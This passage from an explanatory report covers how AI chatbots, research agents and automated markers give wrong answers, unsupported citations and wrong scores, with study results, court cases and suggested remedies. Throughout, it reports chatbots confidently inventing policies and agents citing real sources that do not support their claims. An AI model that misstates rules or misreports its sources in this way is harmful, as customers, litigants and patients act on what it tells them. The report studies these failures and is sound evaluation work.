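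The chatbot also doesn't answer every question. Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots* gives an answer rate of 88% for questions within the chatbot's scope. If both figures held for the same 1,000 questions, 792 would get an accurate answer, 88 an inaccurate or incomplete one, and 120 no answer.

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which tested the chatbot on tax questions after its launch in May 2026, was less enthusiastic. It found the tool helpful for directing people to the right guidance but thought its accuracy might still be limited, according to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). This suggests using the chatbot to find guidance, which needs less accuracy because someone sent to the wrong page has a fair chance of noticing.

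### Preventing and repairing wrong answers

One remedy is for the chatbot to quote the rule word for word instead of paraphrasing it, so that ordinary software can check the quotation against the page. If Air Canada's chatbot had quoted the sentence that excluded claims after travel, Moffatt could have decided whether to fly at full price. But a chatbot canquote an outdated page perfectly, or stop just before the exception. Many people also turn to a chatbot because they can't follow the official wording, so it may need to explain the quotation, and the explanation can contain errors.

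The best way to prevent invented rules is to have the model state a rule only when a passage supports it. Telling the model to stay within its documents isn't enough, as the invented law school shows, so a separate check should compare the answer with the passage before the customer sees it. The check will also block some correct answers, which is acceptable for questions about refunds or benefits, provided the customer can then reach somebody who knows the answer.

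Adding a link and a warning is cheaper but less effective. Alaska's courts now offer their chatbot to the public, and their *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* page tells users to check each answer against the linked pages. Someone about to file a probate form may well check. But Air Canada's chatbot also linked to the correct page, and Moffatt still relied on its answer. Rivers's reasoning also counts against expecting customers to check answers, although Air Canada does not seem to have relied on a disclaimer, so the case doesn't settle whether a clear warning would have changed the result.

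An organisation can honour a wrong answer it has already given. Refunding Moffatt straight away would have cost Air Canada less than the $812.02 it eventually had to pay, even without counting staff time or publicity. To limit abuse, a company could pay only customers who relied on the answer in good faith. This works for refunds and discounts, but New York could not have honoured MyCity's advice about tips without taking money from waiters. It could have waived fines for employers who followed the advice, but someone would still have had to repay the workers.

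### Handing over to a person

From 1 January 2027, California will require companies with more than $500 million in annual US revenue to let customers reach a person, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026). When a customer asks for a human during business hours, the company must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or give them an appointment within one business day. It must not present a chatbot as human, and must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would probably think it was human. Penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, but customers keep their rights under other laws.

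The main weakness of offering a human on request, as a remedy for invented policy, is that the customer has to ask. Unlike someone stuck in a loop of useless replies, a customer who gets a clear, confident, wrong answer has no reason to ask for a human. Restaurant Dive reports that an earlier California law requires food delivery platforms to offer a human when automation can't address a problem. That law has a similar weakness, because a wrong answer can look like a solution. Companies could address this by automatically sending certain questions to staff, such as any question about a refund above $200.

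Moffatt's first flight left the day after the chatbot's answer, so an appointment one business day later might have come too late. The law also would not have covered Cursor at the time, because the company's annual revenue was about $100 million, according to Goldman.

Human agents can be wrong too, as the Canadian auditors' calls show. While lawmakers were considering the bill, a business coalition led by CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, asked them to clarify whether any live representative would do, or only one who could resolve the problem. The final text requires a natural person who provides customer service or support, but doesn't require that person to be able to resolve the problem. Moffatt spoke to an employee on the day of the first booking, and the call didn't correct the mistake. To correct a chatbot's mistake, staff need to see what it told the customer and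 have the current rule in front of them.

PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are already adapting by building handovers into their products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. This pricing removes one reason for a company to keep a customer talking to the chatbot, though the company still has to pay the employee who takes over.

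## Citations that the source does not support

A citation lets readers check a claim, but the cited source may not support it. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, linked to a page that contradicted its answer, and a customer named Moffatt relied on the answer.

### Four ways a citation can fail

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to avoid falls in old age. It replies that balance classes cut falls by 30%, and cites a clinical trial.

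| Failure | Example | Check that catches it | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | Nobody ever ran such a trial | Search for the title or open the link | Seconds, and software can do it |
| The reference misdescribes a real source | The authors or the year are wrong | Compare the reference with a library database | About a minute, and software can do most of it |
| The source does not address the claim | The trial measured balance but did not count falls | Read the source, possibly all of it | Minutes to an hour |
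| The source contradicts the claim | The trial counted falls and found no reduction | Find and read the relevant passage | Minutes, and sometimes a specialist's time |

A reader may have to go through a whole document to be sure that nothing in it supports a claim, whereas a single sentence can be enough to contradict one. *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews* gives an idea of how long checking can take. The models answered within seconds, but researchers then spent 10 to 60 minutes per review evaluating and fact-checking the answers.

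Some citations don't fit the table's categories. In *Prompt matters*, two reviewers checked the citations in chatbots' answers about a urological condition. Some links led to a different source from the one named, but the linked source did contain the information.

A citation can also pass every check in the table and still be unsuitable. For example, a trial with 60-year-old dancers is weak evidence about frail 85-year-olds. *When fluency outpaces provenance* treats suitability as a separate question and argues that the usual way of displaying citations often shows only whether the source exists.

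### Citation precision and recall

Citation recall is the share of factual statements that have a supporting citation. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany.

| Sentence | Sources cited | Sources that support it |
|---|---|---|
| The council closed the pool in March | A | A |
| Engineers had found cracks in the roof | B, C | B |
| Repairs would cost £2 million | B | None (the figure in B is £1.2 million) |
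| A new pool will open in 2028 | None | None |
| Residents have started a petition | D, E | D |

Three of the five sentences have a supporting citation, so recall is 60%. The answer contains six citations, counting B twice. Three of them support their sentence, so precision is 50%. If the chatbot had cited only source A, for the first sentence, precision would be 100% but recall would be 20%.

Researchers define these measures differently, which makes scores hard to compare. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses AI judges to score research agents. An uncited factual claim scores zero for recall, but a citation counts as relevant even if it supports only some of the statement's key points. Source B might pass that test for the third sentence because it discusses the repair bill. Precision would then be 67%, even though the cost in the answer is wrong by £800,000.

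### How errors add up over an answer

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) provide a historical baseline in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. Their system, SourceCheckup, tested seven models on 800 medical questions and checked whether the source supported the statement in 58,000 statement-source pairs. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of responses were not fully supported.

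An earlier version, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), tested five models on 1,200 questions and explains the method in detail. GPT-4 wrote each question from a medical web page, and each model answered it and listed sources. GPT-4 then split the answers into separate statements and judged whether each source supported each statement. A statement passed if any source in the answer supported it, even one listed for something else, so the test was fairly lenient.

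To validate the automatic judge, three doctors independently assessed 284 pairs of statements and sources. The judge agreed with the doctors' majority view 88% of the time, while the doctors agreed with one another 85% of the time on average. Because GPT-4 was both the judge and one of the models being tested, the researchers checked for favouritism with 100 pairs from Claude. Agreement on those pairs was 89%, so there was no sign that the judge favoured GPT-4's answers.

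A low error rate per statement can become a high one per answer. If each statement has probability e of being unsupported, and errors are independent, the chance that an answer with n statements contains at least one is

1 − (1 − e)^n

| Unsupported statements | Answer with 5 statements | With 10 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
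| 30% | 83% | 97% | 99.9% |

Real errors tend to occur together, so the table is too pessimistic. In the 2024 version, GPT-4 with web search made about six statements per answer and supported 69% of them. If the errors had been independent, only about 10% of answers would have been fully supported, but 54% were. One reason is that the model gave no sources in more than a fifth of its answers, which concentrated many of the unsupported statements in those answers. The share of fully supported answers also varied by type of question, from close to 80% for questions based on Mayo Clinic pages to only about 30% for questions based on Reddit posts.

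*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compared AI conclusions with Cochrane reviews, which summarise medical evidence, and found a similar gap between individual facts and whole answers. The reviews supported about 60% of the facts in conclusions from OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool, but across all the systems tested, 94% to 100% of conclusions contained at least one unsupported fact. Some of the unsupported facts may still be true, since a review doesn't cover everything.

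### Research agents in 2026

A research agent searches the web many times and writes a report with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 130 research questions. They then used software to open every cited link and an AI judge to compare each claim with the linked page. These are the results for six of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is on the right topic | Page supports the claim |
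|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Someone who clicks a few links and sees working pages on the right subject will greatly overestimate how well the sources support the claims. A newer model wasn't always better, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5.

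The scoring may exaggerate the problem. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the preceding uncited sentences, so some of the failures may be uncited statements rather than bad citations. The judge also failed claims it was uncertain about.

Letting models search more made their citations less reliable. Onweller and colleagues varied the limit on two models' tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150. Between the lowest and highest limits, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were on the right topic. The researchers think the models confuse facts when they have too many pages to combine. Another possibility is that longer research produces more specific claims, which are harder to support. Either way, a buyer shouldn't assume that a report is more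 reliable because the agent read more pages.

AI models invent sources less often than they cite real sources that do not support the claim. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested web addresses cited by ten somewhat older models and agents. Between 5% and 18% of the addresses did not work. Between 3% and 13% also had no record in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of web pages, so they had probably never existed. The archive is incomplete, so a few may have been real.

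Newer systems did better in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), which tested how well seven agents could find papers on how a heart protein binds calcium. Five of them, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, invented no references in five attempts each. But even the best agent missed about half of the references that experts had collected. In the table above, fewer than half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's claims had support, so a model can cite only real sources and still misreport them.

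None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. One narrow question about a protein also can't show how often an agent invents references in general.

### Lawyers and judges

Legal research companies sell AI tools that retrieve real cases, and some have promised that this would eliminate or avoid hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of these tools and GPT-4 on more than 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%, and GPT-4, which had no legal database, on about 43%.

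Retrieval helped, but even the best of these tools hallucinated in roughly one answer in six. A link to a real case shows that the case exists, but not that it supports the claim. The tests date from 2024 and the products have changed since, so the figures are a baseline and don't show how the tools perform now.

Courts usually rely on each side to check the other's citations. This check failed in a dispute over legal fees between a lawyer, Tom Withers III, and the city of Aberdeen, Mississippi, because both sides had filed briefs with AI-generated errors. Judge Sharion Aycock called it "an unusual scenario", according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors*. On 8 June 2026 she removed all four lawyers from the case, so the clients lost their legal teams. She also barred two of the lawyers from her district's courts for two years and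 imposed fines totalling $8,000, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Boots 4 Lawyers From Case After Both Sides Caught Misusing AI* (2026).

Judges' own orders can contain the same errors. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) describes a July 2025 order by Judge Henry Wingate that temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes. The order attributed four phrases to the law that do not appear in it, and cited statements from four people who are not in the case record. Wingate later said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, on a draft, and that staff had filed the draft by mistake before the usual review.

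The state's lawyers reported errors within two days and the court replaced the order. But the corrected version still cited a case that does not exist. A quick search would have shown this, and a news site questioned the citation that same month. In October 2026 an appeals court cancelled a later order blocking the law and gave the case to another judge, but imposed no sanctions.

A legal filing needs very accurate citations because the court may decide the case on them. It usually cites few enough sources for a lawyer to read every one. A tool with a substantial error rate can still be useful for finding cases, as long as the lawyer reads them before filing.

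### Invented studies in science

In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported about 100 invented references in roughly 50 papers that had passed peer review at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. These were only about 1% of the accepted papers. An invented reference does not prove that a paper's experiments are wrong, but it raises doubts about how carefully the authors checked everything else. Rao and colleagues mention a paper withdrawn from another conference, ICLR, after reviewers spotted AI-generated references.

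An invented study is especially harmful in a clinical guideline, because the guideline's recommendations rest on the studies it cites. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, two models drafted updates to a guideline on a type of lymphoma. The GPT drafts contained 62 errors, including 12 invented studies and 15 cases of misreported study data. The Gemini drafts contained 36 errors. Both models also tended to overstate the evidence, for example by calling modest benefits "practice-changing".

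These were test drafts, and the researchers caught the errors. An invented study is more dangerous in a published review that a guideline committee trusts. The committee may copy the finding without looking for the original study, and doctors who consult the guideline will see a citation to a genuine review. To prevent this, the committee needs to trace the findings behind each recommendation to the original studies.

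The GPT drafts also repeatedly cited real papers with the first and last authors swapped. A doctor can still find these papers, so this error matters much less than an invented trial. A single count of "citation errors" would therefore be a poor basis for deciding whether to use a model.

### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

Two related German publishing companies took Google to court over the AI summaries above its search results, and the court ruled on 28 May (LG München I, 2026). Google's autocomplete suggested searching for one publisher's name with the German word for "scam". The summary for that search began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. It linked the publishers to other companies and claimed that they often changed their names.

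The connections made in Google's summary did not appear in any of the sources it cited. The first source listed was a law firm's warning about a different business and did not mention the publishers. The Munich court treated this as strong evidence that the summary was Google's own statement rather than a display of other people's content.

Google argued that users could check the summary against the links and knew not to blindly trust AI-generated information. The court accepted that users might be able to check but held that this did not remove Google's liability. It compared the summary to a newspaper headline, for which a publisher can be liable even if the article corrects the reader's impression. The summary was complete in itself and contained no warning that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to look further. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful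 if people had to check every link.

The court also pointed out that Google could compare its summaries with the pages behind them. It accepted that this duty might begin only when somebody complains, but the publishers had complained and Google had not made the comparison. The court rejected part of the publishers' request, but its interim injunction bars Google from repeating most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

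Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026), and there seems to be no decision on the appeal yet. The ruling doesn't set an acceptable error rate. Like the decision in Moffatt's case, it makes the company that publishes the answer responsible for checking it, which makes sense when millions of readers would otherwise each have to do so themselves.

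### Do citations make answers safer?

Citations can make answers safer because they let people find errors. The state's lawyers could show that Wingate's quotations were false by comparing them with the law, and researchers could not have measured any of the rates above if the models had given no sources.

Citations can increase trust in answers that nobody checks. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), participants saw chatbot answers with no citations, one or five. They trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but they may have checked because they were already suspicious, so this doesn't prove that checking lowered their trust.

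Doctors interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* said that checking references gave them a sense of security. Some checked them by considering the source's reliability and methods. That is a sensible way to reject a bad website, but it doesn't show whether a good journal article contains the claim it is cited for.

Whether citations help depends on how many people check them. Suppose 1,000 people get a wrong answer, and 500 would act on it if it had no citations. With citations, 600 are inclined to act. If 10% of them check, and 80% of those who check notice the error, 48 people change their minds and 552 still act, which is 52 more than without citations. In this example, citations reduce the harm only if more than about 21% of the 600 check.

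A law firm can require its staff to check citations, so citations are likely to help there. Most people reading a search summary want a quick answer, and for them a citation may do little except make a false statement seem more credible. It would be better for the company to check the citations before anyone sees the answer than to remove them, because removing them would also remove the means of finding errors.

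### Automatic citation checkers

Whether a link works is the easiest thing about a citation to check automatically. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests web addresses and looks for archived copies, then let them correct their own citations. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the paper also classes 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links as probably invented, which doesn't quite fit the 0.6% figure. The program could not classify 10% to 20% of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visits. A much smaller model used the program but kept proposing addresses that the program had flagged.

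Checking whether the page supports the claim is harder. Onweller and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark on which a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 scored only 80% on a combined measure of precision and recall. The SourceCheckup judge did better. Doctors reviewed 110 statements that it had marked as unsupported and agreed with it on 105, though this review doesn't show how many unsupported statements it had missed.

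Suppose a model writes 1,000 cited claims, of which 300 are unsupported, and a checker judges 88% of supported claims and 88% of unsupported claims correctly. The checker catches 264 of the 300 unsupported claims and wrongly flags 84 of the 700 supported ones. If the software removes everything flagged, it loses those 84 supported claims but reduces the unsupported share from 30% to about 5.5% (36 of the remaining 652). If the remaining errors were independent, an answer with ten claims would still have a 43% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim.

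A checker like this could be good enough for background reading, where a stray error does little harm, but not for a court filing or a guideline. There it can help a person decide which sources to read first, but they still have to read the sources for the claims the decision depends on, including claims the checker has passed.

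## Wrong scores

Scores such as exam marks, credit scores and patients' estimated risks can rank people in the wrong order, have the wrong scale, or be wrong because of a processing fault.

### Order, scale and faults

An error of order occurs when the software ranks a riskier person below a safer one. An error of scale occurs when it states the wrong level of risk, such as 20% when the true figure is 40%, though it may still rank everyone correctly. A processing fault can produce a wrong score even when the scoring method is good, for instance if a clerk mistypes an income or the software opens the wrong person's record.

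| Error | Decisions it spoils | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong order | Choosing who comes first | A benefits office has time to investigate 100 claims and picks the wrong 100 |
| Wrong scale | Setting a price, or treating everyone above a fixed risk | A lender expects to lose £200 on a £1,000 loan when it should expect to lose £400 |
| Processing fault | All of these | The office investigates a family because of a neighbour's record |

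The benefits office only needs the riskiest claims at the top of its list. If the software halved every probability, the order of the list would stay the same, so the error would matter to the lender but not to the benefits office.

Developers can often correct the scale of the scores by recalibrating on past cases, which leaves their order unchanged. Wrong order is harder to fix because the model may lack the information needed to distinguish two people. A processing fault is often easy to fix once somebody finds it, but testing the model on clean data won't reveal it.

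### People near the line

Suppose an exam has a pass mark of 60, and marks follow a bell curve around each candidate's true score, with a standard error of 5 points. A candidate with a true score of 62 fails if error lowers the mark by more than 2 points, which happens about 34% of the time. A candidate with a true score of 75 fails only if error lowers the mark by more than 15 points, which happens about once in 740 exams. Errors also help some candidates, since someone with a true score of 58 has a 34% chance of passing.

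Even when marking is equally accurate, the number of wrong results depends on how many people have true scores near the pass mark. If 400 of 1,000 candidates have a true score of 62 and the rest have 75, about 139 people who should have passed will fail. If only 40 have a true score of 62, that number falls to about 15.

Better marking helps candidates near the pass mark less than one might expect. If the standard error were halved to 2.5 points, the candidate with a true score of 62 would still fail about 21% of the time. Getting that below 5% would require a standard error of about 1.2 points.

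Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *RISED*, propose a set of tests for medical software that includes counting the patients close to the threshold. To try the tests, they trained a model on 8,000 synthetic patients and then made small changes to the data of another 2,000. Raising patients' ages by a few per cent changed as few as 2.5% of the model's decisions, while the larger of two amounts of random noise changed 10.1%. The order of the patients hardly changed, with every rank correlation (which equals 1 when two orderings are identical) above 0.95 and an average of 0.981.

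A rank correlation can stay high even when decisions near the threshold are wrong, because it covers everyone, including the many people far from the threshold. Suppose a hospital ranks 1,000 patients and treats the top 500. If an error reverses the order of the 50 patients in the middle, all 50 get the wrong decision, but the rank correlation is still above 0.999.

Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that the changed decisions were concentrated among patients near the threshold. But only 3.6% of patients had scores within 5 percentage points of it, so under the heavier noise, most of the patients whose decisions changed must have had scores that moved by more than 5 points. Random noise is also a crude approximation of the differences between real hospitals' records, and the researchers present it only as a baseline.

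Decisions were mostly steadier on real data, with average change rates between 0.04% and 2.7% on four of the larger datasets. The steadiest model was poor at predicting whether patients with diabetes would return to hospital. Given one patient who returned and one who didn't, it ranked them correctly only about 64% of the time. Its decisions probably changed so rarely because few of its scores were near the threshold.

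### Faults outside the model

In 2025 a technical fault led to wrong marks on about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in Massachusetts's state school tests, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). That is about 0.2% of the essays, but some of the errors were large. A teacher in Lowell noticed that some pupils' marks didn't fit their essays. An assistant superintendent re-marked one that had received 0 out of 7 and gave it a 6.

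The scoring software uses machine learning. *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, from the Massachusetts education department (DESE), explains that trained people first score thousands of essays, which then go into the automated system. People also score 10% of the essays in grades 3 to 8 as a check. If chosen at random, that 10% would have included about 140 of the 1,400 faulty scores. Yet the department said it learned of the fault while districts were reviewing their preliminary results. In grade 10, a person also scores every essay, so a zero for a good essay should show up as a large disagreement between the two scores.

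Flawed code at Equifax, one of the three big US credit-reporting companies, affected far more people. In March 2022 it led to inaccurate credit scores for hundreds of thousands of consumers, according to the NCLC (2025), a consumer law group. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, investigated. According to its *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, the company had introduced "test code" into a live scoring server and sold the inaccurate scores. In January 2025 the regulator fined Equifax $15 million for this and for mishandling consumers' disputes.

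The CFPB (2025) order attributes the wrong scores to a coding error rather than the scoring formula. The same kind of error could corrupt the output of a machine-learning model or a simple table of points, so choosing a simpler method would not have protected anyone. A lender could not have spotted the error, because a wrong credit score looks the same as a correct one.

### Language models as markers

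Language models can now mark work that older software could not read. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Schaus and Ronval (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1,752 handwritten papers from a Belgian mathematics exam for entry to engineering studies. The model decided whether each answer met each of several criteria, such as factorising an equation correctly, and ordinary software added up the points.

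Across the four papers, the model's marks correlated with the human markers' at 0.92 to 0.97. With the pass mark at half the points, the model and the humans agreed on whether a candidate had passed in 92.0% of cases in geometry but only 85.3% in trigonometry. Nearly all the disagreements were over candidates within 1.5 points of the pass mark. In trigonometry the average human mark was 10.2 out of 20, close to the pass mark of 10, which may partly explain the lower agreement.

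Essays seem to be harder to mark. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The models' correlations with the human marks ranged from 0.47 to 0.56, so a school choosing by correlation would see little difference between them. But the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human marks, and the harshest averaged 189 points below. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on the human marks but failed on the marks from one of the harsher models.

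Sunkavalli then corrected that model's scale by comparing its marks with human marks on 100 essays and adding the average difference to the model's marks. Wrongful fails dropped to 10% of all essays, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%, so 26% of the results were still wrong. The correction had fixed the average, and most of the remaining errors probably arose because the model ranked essays in the wrong order or because the human marks were wrong.

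Those human marks came from websites that correct practice essays, so they aren't a perfect standard. The models also had to reply with little more than the numbers, and none was among the strongest of late 2026. But the models looked worse on a set of American essays marked by two trained people. Judged against one person's marks, the other person wrongly failed 4% of the essays, while the models typically wrongly failed about 66%.

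Other research finds the opposite bias. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports a paper in which AI tools typically gave higher marks than people did. Schaus and Ronval also tested a smaller open model, GLM 5.3 Flash, which gave about 5 points too many out of 50 on the calculus paper. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) describes agreement between AI and human markers as specific to the model, the prompt and the institution. A university therefore can't use another university's correction, and needs people to mark a sample of its own students' work to find out whether its software is harsh or generous.

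Scores for mid-level students may also need a separate check. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026), adding GPT-4o to four human markers of physics exams slightly lowered a measure of overall agreement, from 0.94 to between 0.90 and 0.92. For mid-level students, though, it fell from 0.89 to 0.80 at one of the model's settings. If the pass mark is in the middle of the range, small errors are most likely to change these students' results.

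### Marking the same work twice

A marker can give the same wrong score every time, or scores that vary but are right on average, so *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) measures agreement with experts separately from consistency. Schaus and Ronval had Gemini mark the geometry exam four times. Scores differed between two runs by an average of only 0.58 points out of 40, but 5.3% of candidates, about 23 people, passed in some runs and failed in others.

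Scores vary more when the work being marked is less structured. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), models marked each project three times. The three marks differed by almost 4 percentage points on average and were identical for 12% of projects. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent model on one benchmark gave the same judgement in all three runs in 61.3% of cases.

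Part of this variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's output. According to earlier research cited in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), models repeat their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature makes the marks more repeatable but not more accurate, and averaging several runs won't correct a model that is consistently too harsh.

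Marking can also become less consistent over time. In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two models mark 180 graduate reports. When the models kept marking in one continuing conversation, their scores drifted away from the experts'. Starting a new conversation for every answer, as Schaus and Ronval did, avoids this problem.

Starting afresh does not help when the supplier replaces the model. Sunkavalli found that moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average essay mark by 133 points out of 1,000. A school that upgraded between the autumn and spring tests might think its pupils had got much worse. As a simple precaution, the school could have both versions mark the same 20 essays, which would usually have revealed four of the five version changes in the study. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

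### Score ranges and review bands

One remedy is to report a range instead of a single number. With a standard error of 5 points, a mark of 62 becomes "probably between 52 and 72". This helps a teacher decide who might need extra lessons, but an admissions officer still has to accept or reject the applicant. The range also covers only measured errors, so it would not have helped anyone spot the essay that got 0 instead of 6.

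Another option is to move the cut-off if one error is worse than the other. Lowering the pass mark from 60 to 55 would reduce the chance of failing the candidate with a true score of 62 from 34% to about 8%. But a candidate with a true score of 58, who ought to fail, would then pass about 73% of the time. That might be acceptable for a college course with a second exam later, but probably not for a pilot's licence.

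With a review band, the college keeps its pass mark and has a person re-mark every paper that scores near it. If people re-mark every paper that scores between 50 and 70, the candidate with a true score of 62 has less than a 1% chance of failing on the machine's mark alone. The number of papers to re-mark depends on how the marks are spread. If they follow a bell curve with an average of 65 and a standard deviation of 10, about 62% of papers fall inside the band, and the college saves little work. If the average is 80, about 16% do. The second marker can also be wrong, and should mark the paper before seeing the machine's score.

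Texas chooses papers for human marking partly by the software's confidence. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that its scoring engine performed poorly on the answers it had low confidence in, so the state was right to send those to people. But confidence does not show how close a mark is to the pass mark. Software may have fairly high confidence in a mark of 59 that is 2 points out. A college could have people mark both the low-confidence papers and those close to the pass mark. It could also send them a random sample of the rest, because a processing fault can produce a wrong mark that is far from any cut-off.

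### Contesting a number

A score is harder to contest than a sentence because it contains no separate claims that a person can check. Moffatt could show that the chatbot's words contradicted Air Canada's own page. Someone with a credit score of 640 doesn't know what the number should have been. To show that it is wrong, they may need the data behind it, the formula, and perhaps other people's scores. A candidate who fails with a score of 58 may not even suspect an error, since many people correctly receive that score.

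People therefore appeal only if somebody tells them that errors happen and how to ask for a review. Menchaca (2026) reports in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* that Texas schools made 2,758 requests to re-mark written answers in the state's reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in spring 2026. The director of a school accountability group attributed the rise to greater awareness. The 2026 reviews raised more than 13,300 scores, or about one for every five requests, which suggests that many errors went uncorrected when few schools asked. Some scores may have risen only because the second reader was more generous.

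The computer had given 58% of the scores that the state later raised. People had given the other 42%, although they originally reviewed only about a quarter of the tests. These figures don't show whether the computer or people marked more accurately, because the state sends difficult answers to people and the schools chose which tests to query. Officials stress that the engine is not generative AI. The agency says that marking everything by hand would cost another $15 million to $20 million a year.

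An organisation can also look for errors without waiting for an appeal. In its annual review of more than 1.6 million tests, Texas gave about 27,200 students extra credit for short typed answers, according to *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* (Menchaca, 2026). The automated engine had not scored any of these answers. The state also uses the tests to rate schools, so the extra credit raised the ratings of nine schools and five districts.

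Appeals also correct only the errors that lowered a candidate's score. Schaus and Ronval found that some of the largest gaps between Gemini and the human markers came from the humans' mistakes, such as clicking "100% correct answer" for a blank page. Candidates who had lost marks this way usually noticed when they reviewed their papers, but nobody who had gained marks reported it. In a competitive exam, candidates with unreported gains could take places from others.

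Even when a person suspects an error, a right of appeal helps little if the reviewer confirms the existing result without looking at the evidence. The CFPB found that Equifax had ignored documents that consumers sent with their disputes and had written them confusing and conflicting letters about the results.

Breaking a score into parts makes it easier to challenge. In one of Schaus and Ronval's examples, a candidate gets 6 points out of 8, and the model's output includes an explanation that the other 2 were lost for leaving out the negative square root. The candidate can check the page to see whether that is true. This works well for a mathematics exam with a fixed list of steps, but it is more difficult for a fraud score that combines hundreds of facts about a family, where each fact may be correct and the dispute is over what they show together.

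## Missed alerts

Staff can question a wrong score because they can see it, but when an alert is missed, the screen looks the same as it would if the patient were well. A nurse who has eight patients and one alert may therefore assume that the other seven are well. But there may also be no alert because the software hasn't assessed a patient yet, for instance because a blood test isn't back.

A missed alert also leaves no record. Staff notice false alarms and complain about them, because each one sends someone to a bedside unnecessarily. A hospital that hears only these complaints may raise its cut-off for alerts, which causes more unrecorded misses.

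To count the cases its alerts missed, a hospital has to search the records of all its patients, including those without an alert. Even that search doesn't find every case. Researchers often identify past cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that can damage organs, by looking for patients who had blood cultures and antibiotics. An alert could have helped patients whose sepsis was never treated the most, but this method leaves them out, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

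### From the patient to the treatment

An alert helps a patient only if five steps all succeed: somebody takes the measurements and enters them, the patient's score passes the cut-off, the alert reaches a person, that person believes it, and they act in time. If each step works 90% of the time, and failures are independent, only 59% of the patients who need help will get it. The sensitivity a supplier quotes normally describes only the second step.

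An alert system can miss many patients because it lacks the data to score them. Wong and colleagues tested the newer version of a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record software. In a patient's first hour, this version can't give a reliable score until a blood count is available. At the University of Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria for it within that hour and before any blood count, so they had no usable score.

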